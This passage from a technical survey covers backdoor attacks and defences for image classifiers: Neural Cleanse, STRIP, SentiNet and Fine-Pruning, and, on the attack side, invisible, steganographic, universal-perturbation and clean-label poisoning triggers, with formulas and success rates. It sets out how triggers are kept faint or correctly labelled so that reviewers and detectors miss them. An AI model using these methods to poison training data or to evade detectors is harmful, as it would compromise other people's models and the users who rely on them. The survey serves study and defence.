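| plane | 62 | 2 | 0.21 |
| car | 71 | 7 | 0.73 |
| bird | 55 | 9 | 0.93 |
| cat | 58 | 6 | 0.62 |
| deer | 66 | 2 | 0.21 |
| dog | 14 | 50 | 5.19 |
| frog | 69 | 5 | 0.52 |
| horse | 74 | 10 | 1.04 |
| ship | 60 | 4 | 0.42 |
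| truck | 86 | 22 | 2.28 |

The two middle mask sizes are 62 and 66, so the median is 64. The two middle distances from the median are 6 and 7, so the MAD is 6.5 and the denominator is 1.4826 × 6.5, or 9.64. "Dog" has an index of 50/9.64 = 5.19 and a small mask, so the method flags it. The index for "truck" also exceeds 2, but its mask is unusually large, which doesn't indicate a backdoor. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, "dog" would lie only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation. If the smallest mask for "dog" had size 50 instead of 14, its index would be 1.45 and the method would miss the backdoor.

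Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves, on digits, German traffic signs and two collections of faces, using a white square over about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were the Trojaning networks of 2017, whose triggers were a square and a watermark. All six had an index above 3 for the backdoored label, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In the four networks with white squares, the search also recovered something close to the original patch. On MNIST, for instance, it found a mask of size 12 in the right corner, where the real trigger had size 16. In the Trojaning networks, it found patterns much smaller than the real triggers and in other places. For the square, which had size 3,481, it found a mask of size 311. Evidently a smaller pattern can also excite the neurons that the attack uses.

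The method also flagged 23 clean labels in the network that recognised 1,283 people. That is close to the 29 one would expect from the threshold if the values were normally distributed, since 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. Wang and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless because their repair procedure can treat every flagged label. Searching all the labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early and finishing it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others.

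Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern works on images from every class, and that most labels have no backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues later pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind also assume a fixed pattern in the image and fail on triggers such as a change of style.

### A trigger that survives mixing

When a faint picture of a 3 is laid over a picture of an 8, a digit classifier may output 3, 8 or something else. If the 8 also carries a trigger for 7, a backdoored network is likely to keep outputting 7 whatever image is laid over it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) turned this difference into a test that a system can run on each image as it arrives.

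The test makes *N* copies of the incoming image, superimposes a different clean picture on each and feeds all of them to the network. For each copy *n*, the network returns a probability *p* for each of the *M* classes. The score is the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain these outputs are:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}.$$

Entropy is 0 bits when the network puts all its probability on one class, and with ten classes it can't exceed 3.32 bits. A low score suggests a trigger. The formula measures how widely the network spreads its probability on each mixture, not whether its answers differ between mixtures, so a network that gave a different answer each time with high confidence would also score close to 0. The score works in practice because the network usually spreads its probability over several classes when a clean image is mixed with another.

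The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, with a small pasted trigger and *N* = 100, clean images averaged 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30. A threshold of 0.28 should therefore reject about 1% of them by mistake. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, and none of the triggered ones had more than 0.00000001 bits. They also missed no triggered images of German traffic signs. On MNIST with a square trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% let 1.85% of triggered images through. (The text of the paper puts the figure below 1% in all cases, which its own results table contradicts.)

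The size of the trigger hardly affects STRIP, because STRIP doesn't try to reconstruct it. Gao and colleagues tested a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole CIFAR-10 image at 70% transparency, like the blended trigger of 2017. The highest entropy of any triggered image was 0.0024 bits and the lowest of any clean image was 0.0035 bits, so a threshold between them would have made no errors. That gap is narrow, though, and a defender without triggered images couldn't have deliberately placed the threshold in it.

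STRIP depends on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues trained a network in which the trigger caused seven kinds of object to be classified as "horse" 98.2% of the time but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective in this case. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but not by enough for a defender to set a threshold from clean images alone.

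### A localised cause

When a network calls a stop sign a speed limit because of a sticker, the cause lies in one small part of the picture. Grad-CAM, a general tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, draws a heatmap of the regions that speak for a given class. Near the end of an image network, each filter produces a map *A* of where in the picture it responds. Grad-CAM takes the score *s* for class *c*, computes how much it would change with each entry of filter *k*'s map, and averages over the map's *Z* positions:

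$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap}^c = \max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Filters that raise the score get a positive weight, and the heatmap is bright where those filters respond.

A bright spot in a heatmap doesn't prove an attack, since the heatmap for a correctly classified dog may be brightest on the dog's face. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) therefore cuts out the suspicious region and tests it on other images. It keeps the part of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum. To remove ordinary content, it also classifies separate segments of the image, takes the other classes predicted with the highest confidence, and subtracts their heatmaps. It then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean test images and counts how many get the suspect label.

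A large pasted region could change the label just by covering the object underneath. Chou and colleagues therefore also paste random noise of the same shape onto the same images and record the network's confidence. A trigger changes most labels, while the noise leaves the network confident. A benign region either changes few labels or covers so much of the image that noise in its place also lowers the confidence. SentiNet draws a boundary around the values that clean images produce and flags any image outside it.

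Of 400 faces with the square trigger, 368 fooled the Trojaning face network. SentiNet caught 365 of these and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean faces. It did worse on the BadNets traffic-sign network with the flower trigger, where it caught 114 of the 134 triggered signs that fooled the network (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean ones (13%). Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heatmap (12×12 cells instead of 16×16), which makes it harder to cut out the flower alone. SentiNet also caught 98.5% of successful adversarial patches on a network without a backdoor, so an alarm shows that something in the picture controls the label, but not that anyone tampered with the network.

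The method assumes that the trigger occupies a small connected region and still works when moved to another picture. It is also slow. Chou and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 seconds per image, most of it spent splitting the picture into segments. STRIP added about 6 milliseconds in its developers' test, which used ten mixtures per image.

### Dormant neurons

*BadNets* had already reported that some neurons in its traffic-sign network fired only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), two of whom had worked on *BadNets*, followed this up in *Fine-Pruning* with a method that removes a backdoor without first detecting it.

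The defender runs a set *V* of clean images through the network and records the average output of each neuron *k* in the last convolutional layer:

$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V} a_k(x).$$

The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average activation, until accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit. The first removals change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The defender next removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls sharply while clean accuracy holds. After that, the defender begins to remove neurons that the network uses to classify clean images.

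Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg repeated three earlier attacks and stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. The ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces with sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a noise pattern in recordings of spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for Post-it notes on traffic signs. In the traffic-sign attack, the attacker wanted any wrong label, and the rate measures lost accuracy. The ASR dropped sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the ASR has dropped, and so has to use the fall in clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

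Pruning alone fails if an attacker who controls the training makes clean and triggered images activate the same neurons. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's Fine-Pruning therefore adds a second step, a short retraining on clean images, which shifts the weights of the remaining neurons. At best, the two steps reduced the ASR to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%. When Wang and colleagues tried the method on their German traffic-sign network, accuracy dropped quickly. Fine-Pruning also doesn't show whether a network had a backdoor, so a cautious customer would have to apply it to every network and accept some loss of accuracy even in clean ones.

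| Trace | Method | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Loss filter of Turner and colleagues | Poisoned images have wrong labels, and the defender has some trusted images |
| Separated features | Spectral signatures | Clean and poisoned features have distant averages, and the defender can bound the amount of poison |
| Separated features | Activation clustering | Poisoned features form a cluster of their own, with less than half of the class |
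| Small shortcut to one label | Neural Cleanse | One small, fixed pattern works on images of every class, and most labels have no backdoor |
| Trigger that survives mixing | STRIP | The trigger works whatever else the picture shows |
| Localised cause | SentiNet, using Grad-CAM | The trigger fills a small connected region and works when moved to other pictures |
| Dormant neurons | Fine-Pruning | The trigger depends on neurons that clean images hardly use, and the defender has clean images |

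## Small adversarial-style perturbations as triggers, 2018–2021

SentiNet and Neural Cleanse look for a small object that controls the label. From 2018 on, several attacks replaced that object with a faint change spread over the whole image. A triggered image is the original plus small pixel changes, δ, and the attacker trains the network on such images under the target label, as before. In most of these attacks, the attacker computes δ with the methods used for adversarial examples.

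### A fixed mask and a computed one

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, compared a fixed mask with a computed one. For the fixed mask, they divided the image into blocks of 2×2 pixels and brightened the same pixel in every block by a constant *c*:

$$v_{ij} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } i \equiv i_0 \text{ and } j \equiv j_0 \pmod 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

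They mostly used *c* = 10 on a 0–255 scale. If all three colour values rise by 10, the PSNR is about 34 dB, compared with 25.8 dB for Tajalli and colleagues' pasted patch.

The computed mask depends on a source class, such as stop signs, and a target label *t*, such as a speed limit. The method goes through images of the source class. Whenever the network does not yet give *t* to an image carrying the current mask *v*, the method looks for the smallest further change that would achieve this,

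$$\Delta v = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+v+r)=t,$$

adds it to the mask and cuts back every entry that exceeds *c*. To find the change, it treats the network as linear near the image. If the target's score lags behind by *q*, and *w* is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, the smallest sufficient change is *qw*/‖*w*‖². With a tight limit on *c*, the finished mask only moves most images closer to the target class, and the poisoned training has to do the rest.

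Liao and colleagues tested both masks on German traffic signs with five pairs of source class and target label, such as "keep right" and "keep left". They measured ASR only on signs from the source class. The table gives the average over the five pairs for networks trained from scratch, with *c* = 10.

| Mask | Origin of the poisoned images | 4,000 poisoned images | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
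| Computed | Training set | 94.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Computed | Separate images | 88.1% | 90.6% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| Fixed | Training set | 72.1% | 62.9% | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Fixed | Separate images | 22.0% | 48.0% | 54.5% | 50.9% |

The computed mask did better than the fixed mask in every column and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The fixed mask did worst when the attacker could use only a small separate collection. Liao and colleagues think the network then memorises the poisoned pictures instead of learning the mask.

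These poisoning rates were only 1.7% to 4.7%, but the average class in the enlarged training set had about 5,500 images. Adding 10,000 images to a class of that size would nearly triple it, which a count of images per label would show.

The computed mask is not always better than the fixed one. On CIFAR-10, both masks made a network label more than 98% of planes as birds. On MNIST, ten poisoned images with a fixed mask of *c* = 1, the smallest change an image file can store, were enough to make a network label nearly every 0 as a 2. MNIST digits have plain backgrounds, so the images contain few other patterns that could interfere with the mask.

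### Hidden text and small norms

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, went below even that level of visibility with steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. An image file stores each colour value as eight bits, and the last bit changes the value by only one step. Their method replaces it with a bit *b* of the message:

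$$\tilde x = 2\lfloor x/2 \rfloor + b .$$

A value of 142 becomes 143 if the message bit *b* is 1 and stays at 142 if *b* is 0. The usual message was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which takes 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the remaining bits go into the values' second-lowest bits. No value changes by more than 3, and if the message is unrelated to the picture, the PSNR is about 48 dB.

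A network can learn this because every poisoned image has the same bits in the same places. Setting the last bit of a pixel value to 1 raises the value by half a step on average, and setting it to 0 lowers it by half a step, so the poisoned images share a very faint pattern. Longer messages made the pattern easier to learn. Retraining took 300 passes through the data with a 200-character message and 11 with a 600-character one. Li and colleagues reached an ASR of 96.6% on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 4% of one source class, which is 200 images or 0.4% of the training set. On German traffic signs, they needed to poison 22% of the source class to reach 95.1%. These rates, too, cover only triggered images from the source class.

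Their other design adapts the Trojaning attack of 2017. It picks the neuron in the last hidden layer with the largest weight towards the target label, starts from random noise α₀, and adjusts the noise to raise the neuron's activation *A* while keeping the noise small:

$$\min_\alpha \;\theta\,\|A(\alpha) - k\,A(\alpha_0)\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\alpha\|_p .$$

Here *k* sets how far the activation should rise, and θ and λ weight the two aims. The choice of norm determines what the trigger looks like. Penalising the L2 or L∞ norm gives faint noise over the whole image. The L0 norm counts the entries that differ from zero, so penalising it gives a few strongly altered pixels. The network learned the L0 trigger in a few passes but needed more than ten for the L2 trigger. The L0 trigger was also more visible, with an LPIPS distance of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.016 for the L2 trigger and 0.041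 for the original Trojaning patch.

Spread-out triggers still created a shortcut to the target label. When the triggers worked on images of every class, Neural Cleanse flagged the right label for all three norms, though in two cases it also flagged a wrong one. It failed on variants that violated its assumptions about which classes and labels an attack involves.

### One perturbation for most images

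An adversarial example usually works on one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) demonstrated that a single small change can mislead a network on most images. The misled images mostly end up under a few dominant labels, which nobody chose in advance. The paper's hypothesis is that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. An attacker can also choose the label, which gives the targeted version studied in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021):

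$$\min_\delta \sum_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

In *AdvDoor*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021) used such a perturbation as the trigger and reported an ASR of around 98%. The detection methods they tried caught about 37% of the networks with this backdoor and less than 29% of the poisoned images. When the trigger was a patch, the same methods caught all the networks and more than 80% of the images. However, backdoors of this kind work only on digital images, as Guo and colleagues point out, so an attacker can't use a physical object such as a pair of glasses as the trigger.

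### Why a network learns such a trigger easily

When a network learns a patch, it strengthens the link between the target label and a neuron that responds to the patch. No neuron responds to random noise at first, so training has to produce one. An adversarial perturbation already activates features that the network uses to recognise the target class.

A short calculation gives an idea of the difference. Let *s* be the target's score minus the score of the class that the image really shows, and let *g* be the gradient of *s* with respect to the image's *d* colour values. A small change δ alters *s* by about *g*·δ. If every value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the terms cancel and the result is typically about ε‖*g*‖₂, as often away from the target as towards it. If every value moves in the direction that raises *s*, the terms add up to ε‖*g*‖₁. When the entries of *g* follow a normal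 distribution around 0, the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}},$$

or about 44 for an image of 3,072 values. The two changes have the same L2 norm, L∞ norm and PSNR. A universal perturbation has to suit many images with different gradients, so its advantage is smaller, but it pushes most of them the same way.

A network trained from scratch starts with no features for the target class but develops them from the clean images. Universal perturbations computed on one network often work on others, so the attacker can compute the trigger on a surrogate model and expect the victim's network to develop similar weaknesses. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) repeats an argument by Xia and colleagues that strengthening a flaw a network already has is easier than implanting a new one.

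The experiments support this account but do not prove it. Liao and colleagues' computed mask worked about as well at a strength of 6 as the fixed mask did at 10. Making the computed mask stronger steadily raised its ASR, while the fixed mask's ASR fluctuated. But Liao and colleagues compared the computed mask with a regular pattern, not with random noise of the same size. In *Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), a universal adversarial trigger also did better at an equal poisoning rate and trigger size, with an ASR of 82.2% even though all the labels were correct.

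### What the backdoor adds

If the perturbation already pushes images towards the target class, a high ASR may owe little to the poisoning. To find out, one has to show the same trigger to a network trained on clean data. Liao and colleagues did this with their computed mask:

| Largest change allowed (of 255) | Source-class images given the target label without poisoning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
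| 20 | 28.4% |
| 30 | 74.7% |
| 40 | 90.8% |

At a strength of 10, the mask hardly ever worked on its own, but the poisoned networks gave the target label to 88% to 98% of triggered signs, so nearly all of that success came from the backdoor. An attacker would barely need a backdoor at a strength of 40, so poisoning lets the attacker use a trigger a quarter as strong.

Li and colleagues ran a different control for their hidden text, changing the labels of the selected traffic signs but leaving out the message. The ASR was between 0% and 2.1%, compared with 92.6% to 98.9% with the message, so the wrong labels alone did not cause the effect. Their evidence for the neuron-based triggers is weaker. Adding the L2 trigger to test images raised the chosen neuron's average activation from 0.22 to 0.63, but they measured this in the backdoored network, where retraining may have contributed to the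 rise.

AdvDoor's 98% attack success rate doesn't by itself show how much the poisoning contributed, because its trigger is a targeted universal perturbation, which is designed to work even on a clean network.

### A trigger for every class

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, extended the idea from one target label to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. Each class has its own faint trigger, so the attacker can choose the label anew for every image. Planting 1,000 separate backdoors with a hundred or so poisoned images each would take up about a tenth of the training set. *IU* instead gives similar classes related triggers, so that the poisoned images for one class also help the network learn the triggers of its neighbours. A small network generates all the triggers together from a graph that links similar classes. For a class *y* with trigger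 *T*, its training lowers

$$(1-\beta)\,\max\big(0,\; p-\text{PSNR}(x+T_y,\,x)\big) + \beta\, L\big(f_s(x+T_y),\,y\big),$$

where *f*ₛ is a surrogate trained on clean images, *p* is the required PSNR and β balances the two terms. The second term is the objective of a targeted universal perturbation.

With two poisoned images per class, a poisoning rate of 0.16%, the average ASR on ResNet-18 was 72.0%, compared with 0.4% for an earlier attack that used visible blended patterns. With eight images per class (0.62%), the new attack reached 93.8% and the earlier one 92.9%, so the new design matters mainly when the attacker can poison very few images. The abstract of *IU* mentions an ASR of up to 91.3% together with the rate of 0.16%, but the 91.3% comes from runs at 0.62%. At that higher rate, removing the links between classes cut the ASR at a PSNR of 30 dB from 91.3% to 15.1%. On CIFAR-10, which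 has only ten classes to link, a poisoning rate of 0.16% gave an ASR of 23.3%.

Lin and colleagues fitted the triggers to a clean ResNet-18 but do not report testing them on a ResNet-18 trained without poisoned data, so the perturbation alone may account for some of the 72.0%. Their results for a vision transformer, which has a very different design, are easier to interpret. The ASR rose from 5.1% at the lowest poisoning rate to 75.4% at 0.62%, so most of the effect must come from the additional poisoned images.

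### What a reviewer can still see

*IU* calls its triggers imperceptible based on PSNR and enlarged sample pictures, not tests with people. The results for different PSNR settings are less favourable on the other two measures. All attack success rates are for a poisoning rate of 0.62%.

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier visible blend | 19.3 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 | 92.9% |
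| *IU*, 26 dB required | 26.4 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 | 93.1% |
| *IU*, 28 dB required | 28.7 dB | 0.785 | 0.319 | 92.0% |
| *IU*, 30 dB required | 30.0 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 | 91.3% |
| *IU*, 32 dB required | 32.4 dB | 0.897 | 0.235 | 83.4% |
| *IU*, 34 dB required | 34.1 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 | 82.0% |

At a PSNR of 26 or 28 dB, the supposedly invisible trigger leaves the image further from the original than the visible one does, by both SSIM and LPIPS. From 30 dB up, it is closer to the original on all three measures, though at 30 dB a typical colour value still changes by about 8 steps out of 255. Above 30 dB, the attack success rate falls by eight percentage points or more.

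Faint noise is most visible in smooth areas. At a strength of 10, the fixed mask of Liao and colleagues would look like a fine grain in a smooth sky, but a person would not see it in foliage. SSIM scores, calculated with the usual constants, reflect this difference. The score is about 0.76 for a perfectly even patch of mid-grey sky, where all the variation comes from the mask, and 0.996 for a strongly textured window, such as foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2.

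The fixed mask also repeats every two pixels, which concentrates its energy in a few frequencies. Liao and colleagues measured the high-frequency content of both masks at strengths with similar attack performance. The averages were almost equal, but this concentration made the standard deviation about eight times as large for the fixed mask. The computed mask has no such regularity, but blurring the test images cut its ASR by 34.6% and left the fixed mask's almost unchanged.

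These designs all leave the poisoned images visibly mislabelled, but a reviewer has to come across one to notice. If eight of the roughly 1,300 images in an ImageNet class are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 100 images will find 0.6 poisoned ones on average. The loss filter of Turner and colleagues should still work against a mask as weak as that of Liao and colleagues. It should work less well against a stronger universal perturbation, which raises the probability that a clean classifier assigns to the wrong label, though a person would still see that the label is wrong.

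## Poisoned images whose labels are correct, 2018–2026

An attacker can poison only pictures of the target class, such as birds, and keep their correct labels. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-white pattern in the corner, and it mostly failed. Even 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, gave an attack success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes, whereas 75 were enough for a very effective backdoor when the labels were wrong.

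The reason is that a correctly labelled image changes the network's weights less. In the account of patch learning above, a poisoned image strengthens the link between the trigger and the target label in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network already gives the label. For a plane labelled "bird", *p* stays low until the network uses the trigger, but for a bird labelled "bird", *p* soon approaches 1 because the network can recognise the bird without the trigger. If *p* is 0.01 for the plane and 0.99 for the bird, the plane strengthens the link 99 times as much.

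### Making the bird harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues therefore altered the image so that the bird was hard for a network to recognise but still easy for a person. They then added the trigger and kept the label "bird". They tried two kinds of alteration.

The first uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network *G* that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic image. Similar lists give similar images, so moving gradually from one list to another turns one picture into the other through plausible intermediate pictures. Given a bird *x*₁ and, for example, a horse *x*₂, the method searches for the lists that reproduce them best and takes a point in between:

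$$z_i = \arg\min_z \|x_i - G(z)\|_2, \qquad \tilde x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big).$$

At τ = 0 the result is the GAN's copy of the bird, and at τ = 1 its copy of the horse. Turner and colleagues used τ = 0.2, where all the images they inspected still matched their labels. (The printed formula has τ and 1 − τ the other way round, but the paper's figures follow the version given here.)

The second alteration is an adversarial perturbation. The attacker has no access to the victim's network and computes the perturbation on a surrogate model *f*ₛ instead:

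$$\tilde x = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_s(x'),\, y\big).$$

Here *y* is the correct label, so the change makes the surrogate less likely to classify the bird as a bird. The effect often carries over to the victim's network, where it interferes with training instead of misleading a trained classifier. Turner and colleagues allowed changes with an L2 norm of up to 300, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size alters each colour value by about 5 and gives a PSNR of 33.5 dB.

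With the adversarial perturbation and a fully visible trigger, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class, or 0.15% of the training set) gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% for half of the classes. Poisoning more images or perturbing them more strongly raised the ASR, but strong perturbations also made the labels less plausible. Clean accuracy did not noticeably change unless the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. In that case, the network misclassified ordinary images of that class because it had learned to recognise the class by the trigger alone.

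Turner and colleagues also checked whether the network relied on the trigger. They poisoned 300 pictures of cars and tracked the network's loss on them. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that of clean images, or often much lower. Without it, the loss on the same pictures stayed high throughout training, so the network had not learned to recognise these cars by their appearance.

Adversarial perturbations worked better than the GAN, which difficulty alone does not explain. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN's pictures were blurry and had few clear features of any class. A network could classify them by learning only a weak link between trigger and label, too weak to override the features of a sharp picture of a plane when the trigger later appears on one. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the network must learn to follow the trigger despite those features.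 In an experiment that supports this explanation, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images usually improved the attack, but adding enough to erase the object made it ineffective.

### A faint trigger in four corners

Most training programs randomly flip and crop images to add variety. This can move a pattern from one corner to the other side or cut it out of the frame, and Turner and colleagues' one-corner trigger hardly worked under these conditions. They instead put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip left the corners looking the same. With this trigger, random flips and crops increased the ASR. Turner and colleagues suspect that flipping and cropping make the objects harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger.

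A black-and-white pattern in each corner would still look odd to a reviewer. The faint version therefore brightens the pixels that are white in the pattern by 16 steps out of 255 and darkens those that are black by the same amount, instead of replacing them. This changes 108 of the image's 3,072 values and has an L2 norm of about 166, roughly half of what the attack allows for the adversarial perturbation that makes the bird hard to recognise.

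The faint trigger needs more poisoned images. With "dog" as the target label, 75 images were no longer enough, but 300 or more were. The attacker can also make up for a faint trigger by using a stronger one after training, as Chen, Liu and colleagues did with blended patterns in 2017. Wherever the faint four-corner trigger had an ASR above 20%, switching to the full black-and-white pattern raised it to nearly 100%. The pattern is then plainly visible, but only in the triggered images.

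In these experiments, the attacker knows the victim's type of network and has similar data. When Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on a different type of network, trained on another collection of photographs, the attack was weaker but still clearly better than the pattern alone. Their loss filter still ranked some poisoned images as suspicious, but none of those they inspected was clearly mislabelled.

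### Stripes across the image

SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi published in 2019, leaves the bird as it is and adds a pattern of soft stripes. Upright stripes of this kind have the form

$$v_{ij} = \Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{w}\right),$$

where *j* is the column, *w* the width of the image, *f* the number of stripes and Δ their strength. Brightness rises and falls gently from left to right, a little like uneven lighting. The attacker needs no surrogate model and no search, and can add the same stripes to any photograph.

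However, the network can easily recognise the bird in these images, which makes it less likely to learn the stripes. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SIG on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and changes of at most 10 steps out of 255, and the ASR was 0.4%. A fixed pattern on correctly labelled images can therefore fail almost completely when the attacker makes only small changes to a few images, though this result may not hold for stronger stripes or larger amounts of poison.

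### A patch that never appears in training

The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* uses a visible patch as its trigger but keeps the patch out of the training set. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), some of whom designed the attack, illustrate it in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* with the example of making a network mistake mountain bikes for iPods.

The attacker pastes the patch onto a picture of a mountain bike, which gives an image *s̃*, and takes an ordinary picture *b* of an iPod. The poisoned image *z* is a slightly altered copy of *b* whose features *R* are as close as possible to those of the patched bike:

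$$\min_z \;\|R(z)-R(\tilde s)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-b\|_\infty<\epsilon .$$

A reviewer sees an iPod labelled "iPod", with no patch. The network's last layer receives only the image's features, which resemble those of a patched bike, and learns to label them "iPod". When the attacker later shows the network a bike with the real patch, the network produces similar features and assigns the same label.

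Subramanya and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 600 poisoned images and a 30×30-pixel patch. They averaged over ten randomly chosen pairs of classes and counted only triggered images from the source class, such as mountain bikes. The ASR ranged from 34.8% on ResNet-50 to 83.9% on CaiT, a vision transformer. On ViT-Base, another transformer, it was 61.4%, about eight percentage points below the 69.6% for a BadNets attack that used wrong labels and a visible patch in training. Networks trained without poisoned data never gave the target label to a patched image, so the poisoning caused the whole effect.

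The 600 images were only 0.05% of the training set, but they make up nearly a third of an ImageNet class once added to it. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer, which helps the attack because the features stay fixed. If the victim trains the whole network, the features change, and those of the altered iPod may no longer resemble those of a patched bike. Sleeper Agent, a later attack designed for that situation, chooses poisoned images that move the network's weights in much the same direction as openly mislabelled, patched images would.

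### A trigger that resembles the target class

Turner and colleagues make the bird harder to recognize so that the network relies on the trigger. Narcissus, which Zeng, Pan and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the bird intact and uses a stronger trigger instead. The attacker searches for one small change that makes a surrogate model more confident in the target label, much like the targeted universal perturbation described earlier, and adds it to some images of the target class without changing their labels. The added change contains features that the victim's network already links to birds, in exaggerated form and always in the same arrangement.

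Tajalli and colleagues compared Narcissus with the BadNets patch on four datasets, so their results show what an attacker gives up by keeping the labels correct. One of the datasets, Imagenette, contains larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | BadNets, wrong labels, 0.3% poisoned | Narcissus, 0.3% poisoned | Narcissus, higher poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.9% | 100% (at 5%) |
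| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 33.1% | 70.9% (at 0.7%) |
| TinyImageNet | 94.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% (at 0.4%) |
| Imagenette | 86.7% | 13.6% | 86.1% (at 5%) |

On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, the attack with correct labels is much weaker than the patch at the same poisoning rate. On Imagenette it needs about 17 times as much poison to match the patch, and on CIFAR-100 it doesn't match it even when the attacker poisons 70% of the target class. TinyImageNet looks like an exception, but the trigger was also much stronger there, changing colour values in the poisoned images by up to about three times as much as on the other datasets.

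Such a perturbation might fool a clean network too, but the table gives some idea of how much the poisoning adds. On Imagenette, the ASR was 13.6% with few poisoned images and 86.1% with many, so most of the higher figure must come from the additional poison. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was close to 100% at both rates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the poisoning contributed.

All these figures depend on using a stronger trigger at test time than in training. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 24.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.82 for the poisoned training images, compared with 14.9 dB and 0.53 for the triggered test images. The threefold increase in trigger strength multiplies the mean squared error by nine, which should lower the PSNR by 9.5 dB. The measured drop is slightly smaller, at 9.3 dB, probably because no pixel can become darker than black or brighter than white.

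The poisoned Narcissus training images, which a reviewer might inspect, are about as far from their originals as images with the BadNets patch (PSNR 25.8 dB), although the change is spread out. The triggered images are further from their originals than images with a pattern openly blended over the whole picture (21.0 dB). Narcissus could therefore be called invisible only in the training set, and even there the PSNR doesn't support that claim very well.

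### Choosing which images to poison

If the network learns the trigger better on images that are hard to classify, an attacker can also look for images that are already hard. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found such images by training a surrogate on clean data and recording its mistakes. An earlier method counted forgetting events, in which the surrogate classified an image correctly and later got it wrong. Wu, Sun and colleagues also considered which wrong labels the image received, and preferred images that the surrogate confused with several classes over images that it always confused with the same one.

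They tested the choice on correctly labelled versions of the two triggers from 2017. Each attack poisoned 500 images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and a tenth of the target class.

| Choice of images | ASR, pasted patch | ASR, blended pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Highest loss | 52.7% | 59.4% |
| Most forgetting events | 71.7% | 71.1% |
| Forgetting events and variety of mistakes | 82.1% | 84.9% |

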